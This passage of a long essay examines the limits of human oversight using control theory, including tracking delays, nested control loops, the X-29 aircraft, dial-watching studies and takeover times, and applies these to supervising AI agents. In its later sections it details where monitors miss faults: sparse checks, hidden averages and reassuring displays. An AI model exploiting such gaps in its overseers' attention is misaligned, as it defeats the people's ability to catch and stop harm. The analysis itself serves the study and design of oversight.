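| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.2 |

These figures agree fairly well with experiment. In the last column, Elkind's limits of about 1.7 Hz with the target visible and 1.3 Hz with only the error visible would correspond to delays of 0.18 and 0.23 seconds. Both delays are well within the range that people show in other tasks. Delay alone can therefore explain roughly where tracking breaks down.

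The table does not apply to people who have learned the rhythm of a regular target. Carducci and Brown's participants still kept good time with the target at 1.55 Hz, where someone who only reacted to it, with a 0.2-second delay, would have lagged by 112 degrees.

Delay explains only part of what happened above the limit. A person with the ideal gain would never score worse than 1, because the ideal gain falls to zero as the target speeds up. Elkind's subjects did score worse, because they kept making large movements after these had stopped helping. So a person can reach the point where correcting does harm without noticing it, or at least without acting on it.

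### The crossover model

The sine-wave calculation treats the hand as copying the target's movement after a delay. Someone who sees only the error can't see that movement to copy it, and each correction changes the error they see next. Engineers predict the result by modeling the person and the machine together, as one system that turns an error into a movement.

In McRuer and Krendel's recordings, the instructor pilot behaved quite differently with different machines. With the stick that set speed, he moved it in proportion to the error. When the stick set acceleration, he moved it in proportion to how fast the error was changing. Another, relatively untrained person used a stick that set the marker's position directly, and moved it in proportion to the error accumulated over time. In each case the person made up for what the machine did or failed to do, so the combination of person and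 machine came out nearly the same. McRuer and Krendel write it as

open loop = ωc × e^(−Ts) / s.

"Open loop" means the path from the error, through the person and the machine, to the resulting movement, before that movement changes the error. The *s* comes from the Laplace transform, a mathematical tool for describing systems that change over time. Dividing by *s* represents accumulation, and e^(−Ts) represents a delay of *T* seconds. So the marker moves at a speed equal to ωc times the error that was on the screen *T* seconds ago.

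The constant ωc measures how strongly the person corrects. Accumulation divides the response to a swing of frequency ω by ω, so the open-loop gain is ωc/ω. The gain falls to 1 when ω equals ωc, which is therefore called the crossover frequency. Both frequencies are in radians per second, and one cycle per second is about 6.28 radians per second. The person's corrections cancel most of the error at frequencies well below the crossover but have little effect well above it.

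A person who wants to track fast targets needs a high crossover frequency, but the delay sets a ceiling. Imagine that the target stands still and the marker happens to be swinging from side to side. Accumulation makes the correction trail the error by 90 degrees, and the delay adds a further lag of ω × *T* radians. Once the delay's share also reaches 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, the correction is half a cycle late and pushes the marker the wrong way. If the open-loop gain is still above 1 at that frequency, every swing is larger than the one before. The gain there is ωc divided by π/(2*T*), so the loop becomes unstable when

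ωc × T > π/2, or about 1.57.

At this limit the marker swings for ever, with a period of four times the delay and so a frequency of 1/(4*T*). Even the best-sized response to a sine wave stops helping at this same frequency. In both cases the delay equals a quarter of a cycle.

Below the limit the marker settles, but according to McRuer and Krendel's analysis, it does so without overshooting only when ωc × *T* is below about 0.37. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the marker overshoots and swings back, and it takes longer to settle as ωc × *T* rises.

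For targets that moved at up to 0.4 Hz, their typical measured values lie well inside the oscillating part of this range. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula.

| What the stick sets | Crossover frequency | Effective delay (s) | ωc × T | Extra delay before instability (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4.75 rad/s (0.76 Hz) | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Acceleration | 3.25 rad/s (0.52 Hz) | 0.33 | 1.07 | 0.15 |

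Skilled people evidently give up some smoothness for speed. They correct at more than half the strength that would make the loop unstable, and they correct more gently when their delay is longer. With either kind of stick, about 0.15 seconds more delay would make the loop unstable, unless the person noticed and corrected more gently.

The crossover frequency also determines how good the tracking can be. For slow targets, the marker trails by about 1/ωc seconds, which is 0.21 seconds with the speed stick and 0.31 with the acceleration stick. McRuer and Krendel give a simple rule for the relative error when the target's power is spread evenly up to a cutoff frequency:

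relative error ≈ ⅓ × (cutoff frequency / crossover frequency)².

With a cutoff of 0.4 Hz, the rule gives an error of 0.09 for the speed stick and 0.20 for the acceleration stick. Doubling the cutoff quadruples the error, as long as the cutoff stays well below the crossover frequency.

When the cutoff rises above about 0.8 times the crossover frequency, correcting harder increases the error instead of reducing it. McRuer and Krendel calculate that the best response would then be not to correct at all, but they add that a pilot can't do this because an aircraft needs some control to keep flying. Pilots instead reduce their gain sharply. For the speed stick, this reversal would come at about 0.6 Hz, close to where the scores of Elkind's subjects began to worsen quickly, although his stylus set position directly.

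McRuer and Krendel compared results from several laboratories, including Elkind's, and found them remarkably consistent. The model is less accurate far from the crossover frequency, and it applies to practised people who give one task their full attention and see only the error. Its numbers are therefore closer to people's best performance than to that of a tired or distracted person.

The stability condition applies not only to hand movements but to anyone who keeps adjusting a quantity in proportion to an error that is *T* old, whether *T* is a fifth of a second or a day. An operator who resets an AI system's spending limit using hour-old figures can cause the same growing swings, even if each correction is sensible. The operator can avoid them by making smaller corrections or by waiting for each one to take effect.

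### How fast an error can grow before a person loses it

Error can come from the machine as well as from the target or the person's overcorrection. Some machines move away from the desired state by themselves, and they move faster the further they get from it. A pole balanced on a fingertip does this, and a short pole is harder to balance than a long one because it falls more quickly.

In 1966, Henry Jex, J. D. McDonnell and A. V. Phatak turned this into a measuring instrument called the critical tracking task. A line on a screen drifts away from the centre at a speed proportional to its distance from the centre, and the subject uses a stick to hold it there. The instability then increases steadily until the subject loses control of the line. The slight unsteadiness of the subject's hand sets the line moving, so the experimenter doesn't have to disturb it. A trial takes about a minute and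 gives one number, the growth rate of the drift when the subject lost control.

The theory predicts where this should happen. Let *x* be the distance from the centre and *L* the growth rate, so that without any correction

dx/dt = L × x.

The distance then grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/*L* seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Now let the person push back in proportion to the distance seen *T* seconds ago, with strength *k*:

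dx/dt = L × x(t) − k × x(t − T).

If *x* changes slowly, its value *T* seconds ago is roughly its present value minus *T* times its rate of change. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

(1 − kT) × dx/dt = −(k − L) × x.

The distance shrinks only if both brackets are positive. The correction must be stronger than the drift, so *k* must exceed *L*. It must also be weak enough that *kT* stays below 1. No value of *k* can satisfy both conditions unless

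L × T < 1.

The approximation is good near this boundary, where the error changes slowly, and an exact calculation gives the same result. A person who corrects in proportion to a delayed error can contain it only if the error takes longer than 0.69 times the delay *T* to double. This threshold is 0.10 seconds for a delay of 0.15 seconds, 0.14 for a delay of 0.20 and 0.17 for a delay of 0.25.

Near the limit, the person has to choose the strength of the correction more exactly. A correction weaker than the drift lets the line escape, and one that is too strong makes it swing out of control. When *L* × *T* is 0.5, any correction between 1 and 2.5 times as strong as the drift keeps the line stable. At 0.9, the strongest correction that works is about 1.17 times the drift.

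People lose the line before they reach the theoretical limit. Allen and Jex, in *Visual-Motor Response of Crewmen During a Simulated 90-Day Space Mission*, tested four men who lived sealed in a space station simulator for three months. The men also did ordinary tracking runs with a fixed, milder instability, from which Allen and Jex calculated each man's effective delay. Plotted on a scale of 3 to 8 per second, the critical growth rates *L* followed the line

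1/T = 1.52 × L − 0.04.

The product *L* × *T* at the moment of failure was therefore about 0.66 rather than 1. A person with a delay of 0.2 seconds would lose control at a growth rate of 3.3 per second, when the error doubled every 0.21 seconds. A person with a delay of 0.1 seconds would keep control until the error doubled every 0.105 seconds. As a rule of thumb, people can control an unstable system if its error takes at least as long to double as they take to respond.

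The gap between 0.66 and 1 is about what one would expect from an unsteady hand. At a product of 0.66, a perfectly regular controller could still use any correction strength between 1 and 1.8 times the drift. But a person's corrections vary from moment to moment, and the screen has limited width, so an occasional badly judged movement is enough to lose the line. Allen and Jex measured the delay in a different, easier task, and people may tense up and respond faster when they are about to fail, which would make the true product even smaller.

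The limit is stable for a given person. The men's scores levelled off after about 100 practice trials. During the confinement most of them improved slightly, and a man's scores typically varied by only about 7 per cent around the mean. All four did a little worse in the ninth week, when other investigators recorded more hostility and less sleep among them. According to McRuer and Krendel, laboratories were using the task to detect the effects of alcohol, drugs and fatigue.

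The constant 1 in the condition *L* × *T* < 1 depends on how the controller works. A controller that responds to the error's rate of change as well as its size can in theory keep control as long as *L* × *T* is below 2. The shortest doubling time it can handle then falls to about 0.35 × *T*.

People lose most of this advantage because judging the rate takes time. With McRuer and Krendel's typical delays, the theoretical limit would rise only from 5.6 per second (1 divided by 0.18) to 6.1 (2 divided by 0.33). Allen and Jex's subjects also had a harder version of the task, in which the machine was more sluggish and they had to judge the rate just to keep it stable. Allen and Jex explain that scores were lower in this version because of the longer delay.

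A controller with an exact model of the machine could go further still. It could account for the corrections it had already made, calculate where the line would be *T* seconds later, and correct for that position. In theory, this would remove any upper limit on *L* × *T*. In practice, any error in measuring the line's position keeps doubling during the delay. If the delay is 0.2 seconds and the error doubles every 0.05 seconds, the error is 16 times as large by the time the correction arrives. A better strategy can therefore raise the limit, but only for someone who knows the system well and can measure it accurately.

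### Pilot-induced oscillation

Pilots sometimes encounter this instability. In a pilot-induced oscillation, the aircraft begins to swing, and the pilot's late corrections keep the swing going or make it larger. Despite the name, the oscillation arises from the pilot and the aircraft together, since the same pilot may fly another aircraft in the same way without trouble.

*Simulator Study of the Effect of Control-System Time Delays* (Riley and Miller, 1980) describes an oscillation caused by the pilot's own corrections on the fifth free flight of the Space Shuttle orbiter's landing tests. The first four landings had no such problem. On the fifth, the pilot had to touch down at a particular spot on a concrete runway, and he came in too high and too fast. As he worked the controls to reach the spot, the nose began to swing up and down, with the control surfaces moving at their maximum speed.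 One wheel then touched the ground first and tipped the orbiter sideways.

The pilot tried to level the wings, but the control software gave priority to his nose-up and nose-down commands and locked out the others. The ailerons, which roll the aircraft, did not move for nearly 0.8 seconds. By then his command no longer suited the orbiter's motion, and the orbiter began to rock from side to side as well. Both oscillations stopped when he let go of the controller.

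In the crossover model, if the 0.8-second delay had been permanent and the pilot had added a typical 0.18 seconds of his own, the loop would have been stable only for crossover frequencies below 1.6 radians per second, a third of the usual value for a control that sets speed. At that limit, the aircraft would have rocked about once every four seconds (0.26 Hz). This frequency is calculated for a simplified loop, and the real lockout was intermittent, but any pilot could see a swing that slow and match it by hand.

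The people who analysed the flight blamed the rocking mainly on the lockout, and the remedy was to leave the pilot some control over roll at all times. They also suspected the ordinary delays of the digital control system. Riley and Miller later tested this by simulating an orbiter with almost all of these delays removed, then adding delay between the hand controller and the simulated aircraft in steps of about 31 milliseconds. Two astronauts, two research pilots and an engineer used the simulator to follow another aircraft. One of the astronauts had flown the real orbiter in the landing tests.

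Oscillations appeared when the added delay was about as long as the orbiter's own. With more delay they became more frequent and tracking got worse, and with less delay they disappeared. The same five people flew the same simulated aircraft with and without the delay, so the experiment is good evidence that delay alone can cause oscillations. It cannot show exactly what happened on the runway, because it used a simulator, a small group and a task other than landing.

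The target in this experiment climbed or descended so slowly that a full cycle would have taken two minutes. This is about sixty times slower than the half cycle per second that people follow comfortably. Tracking still broke down, because the subjects' own corrections produced much faster movement than the target's. A person working through a machine that responds late can therefore fail even at a slow task.

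According to the National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), the simplest oscillations begin with a pilot reacting to errors, but the pilot may end up moving in step with the oscillation. The rhythm that helps people track a regular target can then keep them repeating the movement they are trying to stop. Delay is only one possible cause, and McRuer (1995) used famous cases to show that many kinds of interaction between pilot and aircraft can end in severe oscillation.

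Letting go worked for the orbiter because it settled once the pilot stopped correcting it. In the critical tracking task, an operator who let go would lose the line immediately. Someone whose corrections are making things worse therefore needs to know what the system will do if left alone, and a display of the error doesn't show that.

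## Must an overseer follow everything the system does?

People already oversee machines whose changes they cannot follow. In many modern fighters, computers move the control surfaces dozens of times a second while the pilot decides where the aircraft should go. If this counts as oversight, the argument from tracking fails at its second step, because a person can oversee a system without reproducing its movements. But the arrangement works only under certain conditions, which not every fast system meets.

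### Manual and supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied how people work with remote and automated machines, distinguished between manual and supervisory control of a remote robot. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) explains that under manual control the operator continuously controls all the robot's movements, while under supervisory control the robot has some autonomy. Elkind's subjects were manual controllers because they moved the circle themselves.

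Sheridan listed five jobs for a supervisor: planning the task, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the result. Only monitoring and intervening have to keep pace with the machine, because planning and instructing happen before it starts and learning happens after it stops.

The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* describes two common forms of such control. In one, the person is on the loop. The machine runs by itself, and the person checks it from time to time and changes its program if necessary. In the other, the machine accepts an instruction, carries it out, reports the result and waits for the next. The person is then in the loop between instructions, but not while the machine is carrying one out.

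Delay is a good reason to work by separate instructions. An operator on Earth who controls a robot on the Moon sees the result of a movement about three seconds after commanding it. The operator's own reaction adds a fifth of a second, which brings the total delay to about 3.2 seconds. According to the crossover model, the operator could then remove only about 12 per cent of the visible error each second without overshooting.

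Sheridan, Bürki-Cohen and Corker describe the usual solution, "move and wait", in *Human Transient Into-the-Loop Simulation for NGATS*. The operator commits to a small step without feedback, waits for the robot to finish and settle, then looks and chooses the next step. Because the operator never corrects a half-finished movement, the growing swings described in the last section cannot start. The method assumes that nothing dangerous happens during the wait.

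### Loops inside loops

Supervisory control usually involves nested loops. A fast inner loop does the work, and a slower outer loop sets the inner loop's goals and limits. For example, an autopilot holds a heading in an inner loop, while the air traffic controller who assigns that heading is part of an outer loop.

If the inner loop works well, the person in the outer loop can treat it as a machine that does what it is told after a short lag. This lag matters less as the inner loop gets faster. Suppose the inner loop behaves like a simple lag, with a crossover frequency *n* times that of the outer loop. At the outer loop's crossover frequency, it then adds a phase lag of

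φ = arctan(1/n).

The extra lag is 45 degrees if the two loops are equally fast, 18 degrees if the inner loop is three times as fast, 11 degrees at five times and 6 degrees at ten times. Engineers routinely nest loops in process control, and textbooks in that field usually recommend an inner loop five to ten times as fast as the outer one, with about three times as the minimum.

The speed of the overseer's loop relative to the system's matters more than the speed of either loop alone. Sheridan and colleagues simulated a simple aircraft under delayed, intermittent control. When they made the aircraft's lag, the delay and the interval between corrections ten times as long, and the corrections a tenth as strong, the response had exactly the same shape but took ten times as long. By the same reasoning, a person who adjusts a target once an hour can comfortably supervise a loop that settles in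 five minutes. Someone who adjusts it every minute, before the loop has settled, may set off oscillations.

According to Sheridan and colleagues, today's air traffic control avoids these oscillations because it uses a move-and-wait strategy. A controller gives a heading by voice, the pilot enters it, and nobody keeps changing it while the aircraft turns. They warned against replacing this with continuous corrections from the ground. In their simulations of two nested loops, longer delays in the outer loop produced larger oscillations and eventually instability.

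The outer loop must also avoid interfering with the inner loop's job. In July 2002, two airliners were about to collide over Überlingen in Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system told the crew of a Boeing 757 to descend and the crew of a Tupolev 154 to climb. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend, its pilot obeyed the controller, and the aircraft collided. Either the system's plan or the controller's might have worked on its own. Sheridan and colleagues describe this as a slow outer loop interfering with a fast inner one.

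The inner loop must also stay within known limits. In a lecture on dangerous control systems, the engineer Gunter Stein (2003) stressed that an inherently unstable machine is only locally stable under control. Its controller can correct small disturbances but not every large one, because motors and control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. A supervisor who demands more than the inner loop can deliver may lose control of the machine.

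### An aircraft no pilot could balance

The X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings, shows that nested loops can work well but may leave little margin. NASA and the US Air Force flew two of them between 1984 and 1992. The aircraft was unstable in pitch, so if its nose rose slightly, the airflow pushed it up further. Gera (1986) wrote in *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* that before its first flight the aircraft seemed like "a reversed weather vane".

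The table compares the speeds involved. The inner-loop crossover comes from *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025), which models the aircraft flying low at nine tenths of the speed of sound. McRuer and Krendel measured the pilot's crossover range in ordinary tracking tasks.

| What | Speed |
|---|---|
| Pitch error without control, worst case | doubles in 0.14 to 0.15 s |
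| Computer's pitch corrections | 40 a second, one every 0.025 s |
| Inner loop's crossover frequency | 14.3 rad/s (2.3 Hz) |
| Pilot's crossover frequency | 3.25 to 4.75 rad/s (0.5 to 0.8 Hz) |
| Pilot's delay in a design model | 0.3 s |

The pilot's delay of 0.3 seconds comes from the deliberately simple pilot model in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft* (Bosworth and Cox, 1989). In that time, an uncorrected pitch error would double twice. The computer would make 12 corrections in the same time, and the error could grow by only about 12 per cent between corrections.

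A person would need an effective delay of about 0.14 seconds to hold the nose steady, according to the doubling-time condition as Allen and Jex measured it. Quick people may manage this in a laboratory with a stick that acts at once. In the X-29, the mechanism that moves the control surfaces would add about 0.05 seconds, and the pilot would have to sustain the effort for the whole flight while doing everything else.

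Stein's lecture offers another way to compare a person with a computer. Feedback reduces disturbances at some frequencies only by magnifying them at others, and an unstable machine makes the price higher. If the error grows at a rate *p* and the controller is reliable up to a frequency Ω, the magnification must reach at least

e^(πp/Ω)

at some frequency. Stein takes a human controller to be good up to about 2 Hz, or 12.6 radians per second. Grauer puts the X-29's design growth rate at 6 per second, and the usable range of its control system at about 40 radians per second. The minimum magnification is then 4.5 for a person and 1.6 for the control system. Engineers usually want less than 2. Even the real control system exceeded this in some conditions, with a magnification of 2.7 in Grauer's worst case, and the X-29 needed exemptions from the military's normal stability requirements.

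Judged by their crossover frequencies, the inner loop was only three to four and a half times as fast as the pilot, close to the textbook minimum. Comparing the computer's forty corrections a second with the pilot's half a cycle a second would give a ratio of eighty, but Grauer found that the moving parts, together with the control formulas, limited the loop's usable range more than the computer did. Anyone who infers a safe separation from an AI system's processing rate could overestimate it in the same way.

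With loops this close in speed, pilots could not follow the inner loop's individual corrections, but they noticed when it was slow and complained that the aircraft responded sluggishly in pitch. Bosworth and Cox adjusted four settings in the control software, which doubled the initial pitch acceleration, and the pilots reported a marked improvement. A supervisor can therefore judge a fast loop by its results if they are slow enough to perceive.

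Engineers on the ground supervised the aircraft even more slowly, with days to think about a control loop that corrected itself every fortieth of a second. After each flight, they calculated how close the control system had come to instability. Gera reports that any unexpected difference between flight data and prediction was enough to stop them from trying faster or more demanding flights until they understood it.

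The pilot could supervise the inner loop, however, only because other machinery handled the loop's failures. Nobody expected the pilot to take over from the computers. The aircraft had three, each with an analogue backup, and the design had to remain safe after two sensor failures. If all control had failed in the worst conditions, a small pitch error would have grown about a hundredfold in the first second, unless the aircraft broke up or began to move differently before then.

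### How often a watcher must look

A supervisor who does not follow a system continuously must still check it at a minimum rate, which the sampling theorem gives. To reconstruct a signal with no frequencies above *W* cycles per second, an observer must sample it at least 2*W* times a second. An observer who can also see how fast the signal is changing at each sample needs only *W* samples a second.

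In 1964, the psychologist John Senders published an experiment that tested whether people look at instruments in this way. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe how five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers moved randomly, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. Senders filmed the students' eyes and found that the number of glances per second at each dial closely followed

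glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44 × W.

So the students looked at the slowest dial about once every four seconds and at the fastest about 1.6 times a second, a little more often than the theorem requires. Across all four dials, they made about three glances a second. That left about a third of a second for each glance, including the eye movement, so they had little time for a fifth dial or a faster one.

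Senders later repeated the experiment with six dials, whose bandwidths ran from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz and added up to the same total. The relationship was again almost perfectly linear but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61 × *W*. The students looked at the fastest dial about 0.47 times a second, half as often as the basic theorem requires. The lower rate could be explained if they also read the pointer's speed, but that would not explain why the four-dial result was so different. Senders thought people may also forget where the slow pointers were and look back to check.

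Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial task with 86 students and modern eye-tracking equipment, and found nearly the same slope. Pointers crossed the threshold about once a second, and the students caught only about half of the crossings (48 per cent in the first video and 51 per cent in the seventh). A key press within half a second of a crossing counted as a catch, so some catches may have been luck.

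The students did worst on the slowest dial, catching only 31 per cent of its crossings. People can therefore miss events on a slow signal even when they could easily follow it alone. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) gives a theoretical account in which attention is a single channel and signals queue for it. While the watcher attends to one signal, another has to wait, and its event may be over before the watcher looks at it.

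People also vary how often they check a dial depending on what it shows. The students in the 2018 experiment were two to three times as likely to be looking at a pointer near the threshold as at one 45 degrees away, and they looked more at fast-moving pointers. Their glances followed bandwidth much more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen than at the edges.

An overseer's task is usually easier than reconstructing a signal. Senders and colleagues point out that most people who watch instruments only want to know whether a value has left its acceptable range. How often they need to look depends on how close the value is to its limit, how much it varies and how serious a missed alarm would be. In the 1964 experiment, they explain, how often people looked at each dial matched its bandwidth because all the dials varied by the same amount and were equally far from their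 thresholds.

For a fault that stays visible until someone deals with it, the bandwidth of the system drops out altogether. A person who looks every *D* seconds finds the fault at most *D* seconds late, so oversight is possible if

D + time to understand and stop the fault < time to irreversible harm.

But if the sign of a fault lasts only *d* seconds, less than the interval *D* between checks, the chance of seeing it is *d*/*D*. Someone who checks every ten seconds would miss nine out of ten signs that last one second, unless the system recorded them.

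Checking a system too rarely can also create false signals. *An In-Flight Interaction of the X-29A Canard and Flight Control System* (Kehoe, Laurie and Bjarke, 1990) describes an example from the X-29 aircraft. Its canards, small movable wings near the nose, vibrated at 26.5 Hz. The flight computer took 40 samples a second, which can represent frequencies only up to 20 Hz, so the vibration appeared in the data as a movement at 13.5 Hz, the difference between 40 and 26.5. The computer responded by sending commands to the control surfaces.

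A filter should have removed the vibration first, but it was set for 80 samples a second. The hardware, taken from another aircraft, did take 80 samples a second, but on the X-29 it split them between pitch and the other axes. Engineers noticed the false signal in data sent to the ground, but the pilot could not feel it. The signal stayed small and did not make the aircraft unstable.

People who check a system at regular intervals can make the same error. If the load on a server peaks every 25 hours and someone checks it every 24, the readings rise and fall smoothly over 25 days. The person may look for a monthly cause of something that happens about once a day.

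### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The control loops described so far explain how a slow person can direct a fast machine, but not what makes that direction worthwhile. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) addressed this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophical account that Baum and Laux cite. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons.

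Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned and the relevant facts of the situation. This sense of tracking is unrelated to hand movement. For example, a car tracks a reason if it slows down near a school because children may run into the road, and would not slow down for that reason on an empty motorway.

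Their second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. This person does not have to act at the moment of the decision. A designer who understood the car and its likely surroundings could satisfy the condition months before the car reached the school.

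On this account, following a system's movements is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. When an X-29 pilot pulls up to avoid another aircraft, the plane responds to the pilot's reason, even though computers choose every movement of its control surfaces. A gunner may keep a sight exactly on a moving vehicle without knowing that it carries civilians, in which case the gun does not respond to the reason that matters most, the presence of those civilians.

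The account does not settle questions of speed. Reasons can change faster than a person can pass them on, as when a child steps into the road, and the system must then detect the change itself. The two conditions also do not specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons, or how soon someone must be able to stop it when it does not, so it is still necessary to compare the time oversight takes with the time to irreversible harm.

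### When separation fails

Separation works only if the fast loop is limited to work that nobody needs to judge step by step. The X-29's canards meet this condition, because only the combined effect of their movements matters to anyone. But if an AI agent makes 600 payments an hour and each one decides whether a particular family receives its benefits, every payment matters to someone. A supervisor who checks the hourly total is overseeing the spending, but hasn't checked whether the agent made the right decision about each family.

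Sometimes people can make the judgment in advance by writing a rule, which Baum and Laux would count as anticipatory control. A rule may not be enough if the right decision depends on details that appear only in each case. Somebody then has to examine the cases, and the second premise of the argument from tracking becomes true again for that system. The time needed to judge each case then limits the overseer, and it is usually far longer than the time needed for a hand movement.

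Separation also fails if the supervisor can't see errors in the fast loop. When Bosworth and Cox retuned the X-29, its pilots were pleased with the improvement. But flight data showed that the phase margin, the extra lag the control loop could tolerate before becoming unstable, was significantly smaller than Bosworth and Cox had predicted. They suspected that flaps near the tail were reaching their maximum speed.

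An average can hide faults in much the same way. If a payment agent wrongly rejects one claim in a thousand, its success rate is 99.9 per cent. When it starts working ten times as fast, ten times as many people lose their payment each hour, but a supervisor who watches only the success rate sees no change.

Learned controllers are a harder problem, because a supervisor may not know the limits within which the inner loop is reliable. The X-29's engineers knew its control formulas and had chosen its settings. They checked their mathematical model against flight measurements, then used a more detailed simulation to make sure that violent manoeuvres would not send the aircraft tumbling. The loss of phase margin still surprised them.

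A controller that learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error may have no comparable formulas for engineers to analyse. It can perform well in the situations covered by tests and still fail in a slightly different one. Its supervisor does not know which readings should count as a warning unless someone can prove bounds on its behaviour or a separate mechanism enforces them.

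## How long do people take to notice, understand and stop a fault?

A person who supervises a fast system does not have to follow its movements, but does have to deal with its faults before they do lasting damage. The delay that matters is then the whole oversight time, which is usually far longer than the hand's fifth of a second. It has five parts, and together they must fit into the time available:

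time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the stop to take effect < time to irreversible harm.

Suppose an agent starts paying the wrong people. Its supervisor checks the totals every ten minutes, so the fault may go unnoticed for that long. Reading the log takes another four minutes, and deciding whether to halt everyone's payments takes one. Pressing the stop button takes a few seconds, but payments already in the queue keep going out for another minute. The total can reach about sixteen minutes, and pressing the button takes up less than one per cent of that time.

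A person may acknowledge an alarm within a second and still not understand it a minute later. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording three things when an agent hands control to a person: how long the person takes to acknowledge the handover, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

### Reacting to a signal

People respond fastest when they expect a signal and have only one response to make. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button whenever a bold black-and-white target appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the screen and mouse. They also subtracted the time each person needed to make a quick finger movement, and estimated that detecting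 the target took about 131 milliseconds. People in their early sixties were only about 20 milliseconds slower than those around twenty.

These conditions were close to ideal. A target appeared every one to two seconds, the participants had nothing else to do, and the test lasted about four minutes. They still failed to respond in time to about 3 per cent of the targets.

People take longer to respond when they must choose between several responses. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* compares two large studies in which people chose between four responses. Response times averaged 556 milliseconds in a group with an average age of 48, and 728 milliseconds in a group aged 56. The age difference explains only a small part of the gap. Differences in computer equipment can change such results by more than 100 milliseconds, so the estimate can't be much more precise than about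 half to three quarters of a second.

When one signal soon follows another, people respond more slowly to the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. The usual explanation is that people can perceive two signals at once but can choose only one response at a time.

Suppose a person takes 0.10 seconds to see a signal, 0.15 to choose a response and 0.08 to move. They respond to a single signal in 0.33 seconds. If a second signal appears 0.05 seconds after the first, they have seen it by 0.15 seconds, counting from the first signal, but they cannot start choosing a response to it until they finish choosing the first one at 0.25. The second response is therefore delayed by 0.10 seconds and comes 0.43 seconds after its signal.

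A delay of a tenth of a second seldom matters to an overseer, but harder decisions queue in the same way. If two alarms arrive together and each takes four minutes to understand, one person needs eight minutes to understand both. If alarms keep arriving faster than one every four minutes, that person never catches up.

### Taking over and staying alert

The most thorough measurements of people taking back a task from a machine come from studies of automated driving. In a typical experiment, a car in a simulator drives itself until an alarm sounds, and the experimenter times how long the driver takes to brake or steer. Drivers take about three seconds on average, more than ten times as long as people take to respond to a target they are waiting for. They have to look up, find the hazard and get their hands and feet into position.

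Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed average takeover times from 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road. They took over faster after an alarm they could hear or feel than after one they could only see. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

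*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, a separate meta-analysis of 42 papers, examines how side tasks affect the time drivers take to resume control from an automated car. It distinguishes between a task's demands on the eyes, ears, hands and mind, because reading a message and listening to the radio disengage a driver from driving in different ways.

An average takeover time is a poor basis for a safety limit. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions with a longer average, so the slowest drivers are furthest behind the average when it is already long. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that individual drivers may take much longer than the average and that collisions come from these outliers. They add that the meta-analysis measured how soon drivers took over, not how well they drove afterwards.

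In these experiments an alarm usually tells the driver when to act. Without one, the person has to keep watching, and people do this badly when little happens. For *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps for two hours. Now and then it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed these jumps more often after the first half hour, although the jumps were no harder to see.

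Mackworth's observers knew what to look for. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people who supervise AI agents also lose practice at the work itself, and with it the ability to recognise when something is wrong. If so, they will take longer both to notice a fault and to understand it. The paper draws on research into other kinds of automation and does not measure how quickly people who supervise AI agents lose this ability.

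### Reading and understanding

An alarm may alert a person to a fault in an AI agent, but the person usually has to read to find out what the fault is. Adults read English non-fiction silently at about 238 words a minute, according to *How Many Words Do We Read Per Minute?* (2019), Marc Brysbaert's analysis of 190 studies. At that speed, a 3,000-word log takes nearly 13 minutes. Logs and code probably take longer to read carefully because they contain file names, symbols and references to earlier lines. Skimming is faster, but the reader may miss the line that shows the fault.

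In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) timed twelve employees of a large technology company as they checked an agent's finished work. The agent had searched the web to answer questions. The employees saw each answer with a record of the agent's steps and screenshots, and decided whether the answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

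With an ordinary record of steps, the participants took 233 seconds on average and judged 73 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they took 221 seconds and were right 77 per cent of the time. There were only twelve participants, so neither difference is reliable. A timer turned red after five minutes, so people might have taken longer without it.

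The new display made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. The display showed a green tick for each requirement the agent rated as met, even when the rating was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks reassured people.

Four minutes is probably a low estimate for harder work. These participants knew they had to judge an answer and had no other task. Some looked up the answer themselves, which a reviewer can't do when an agent has spent a day changing a large program.

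### Ten bits a second

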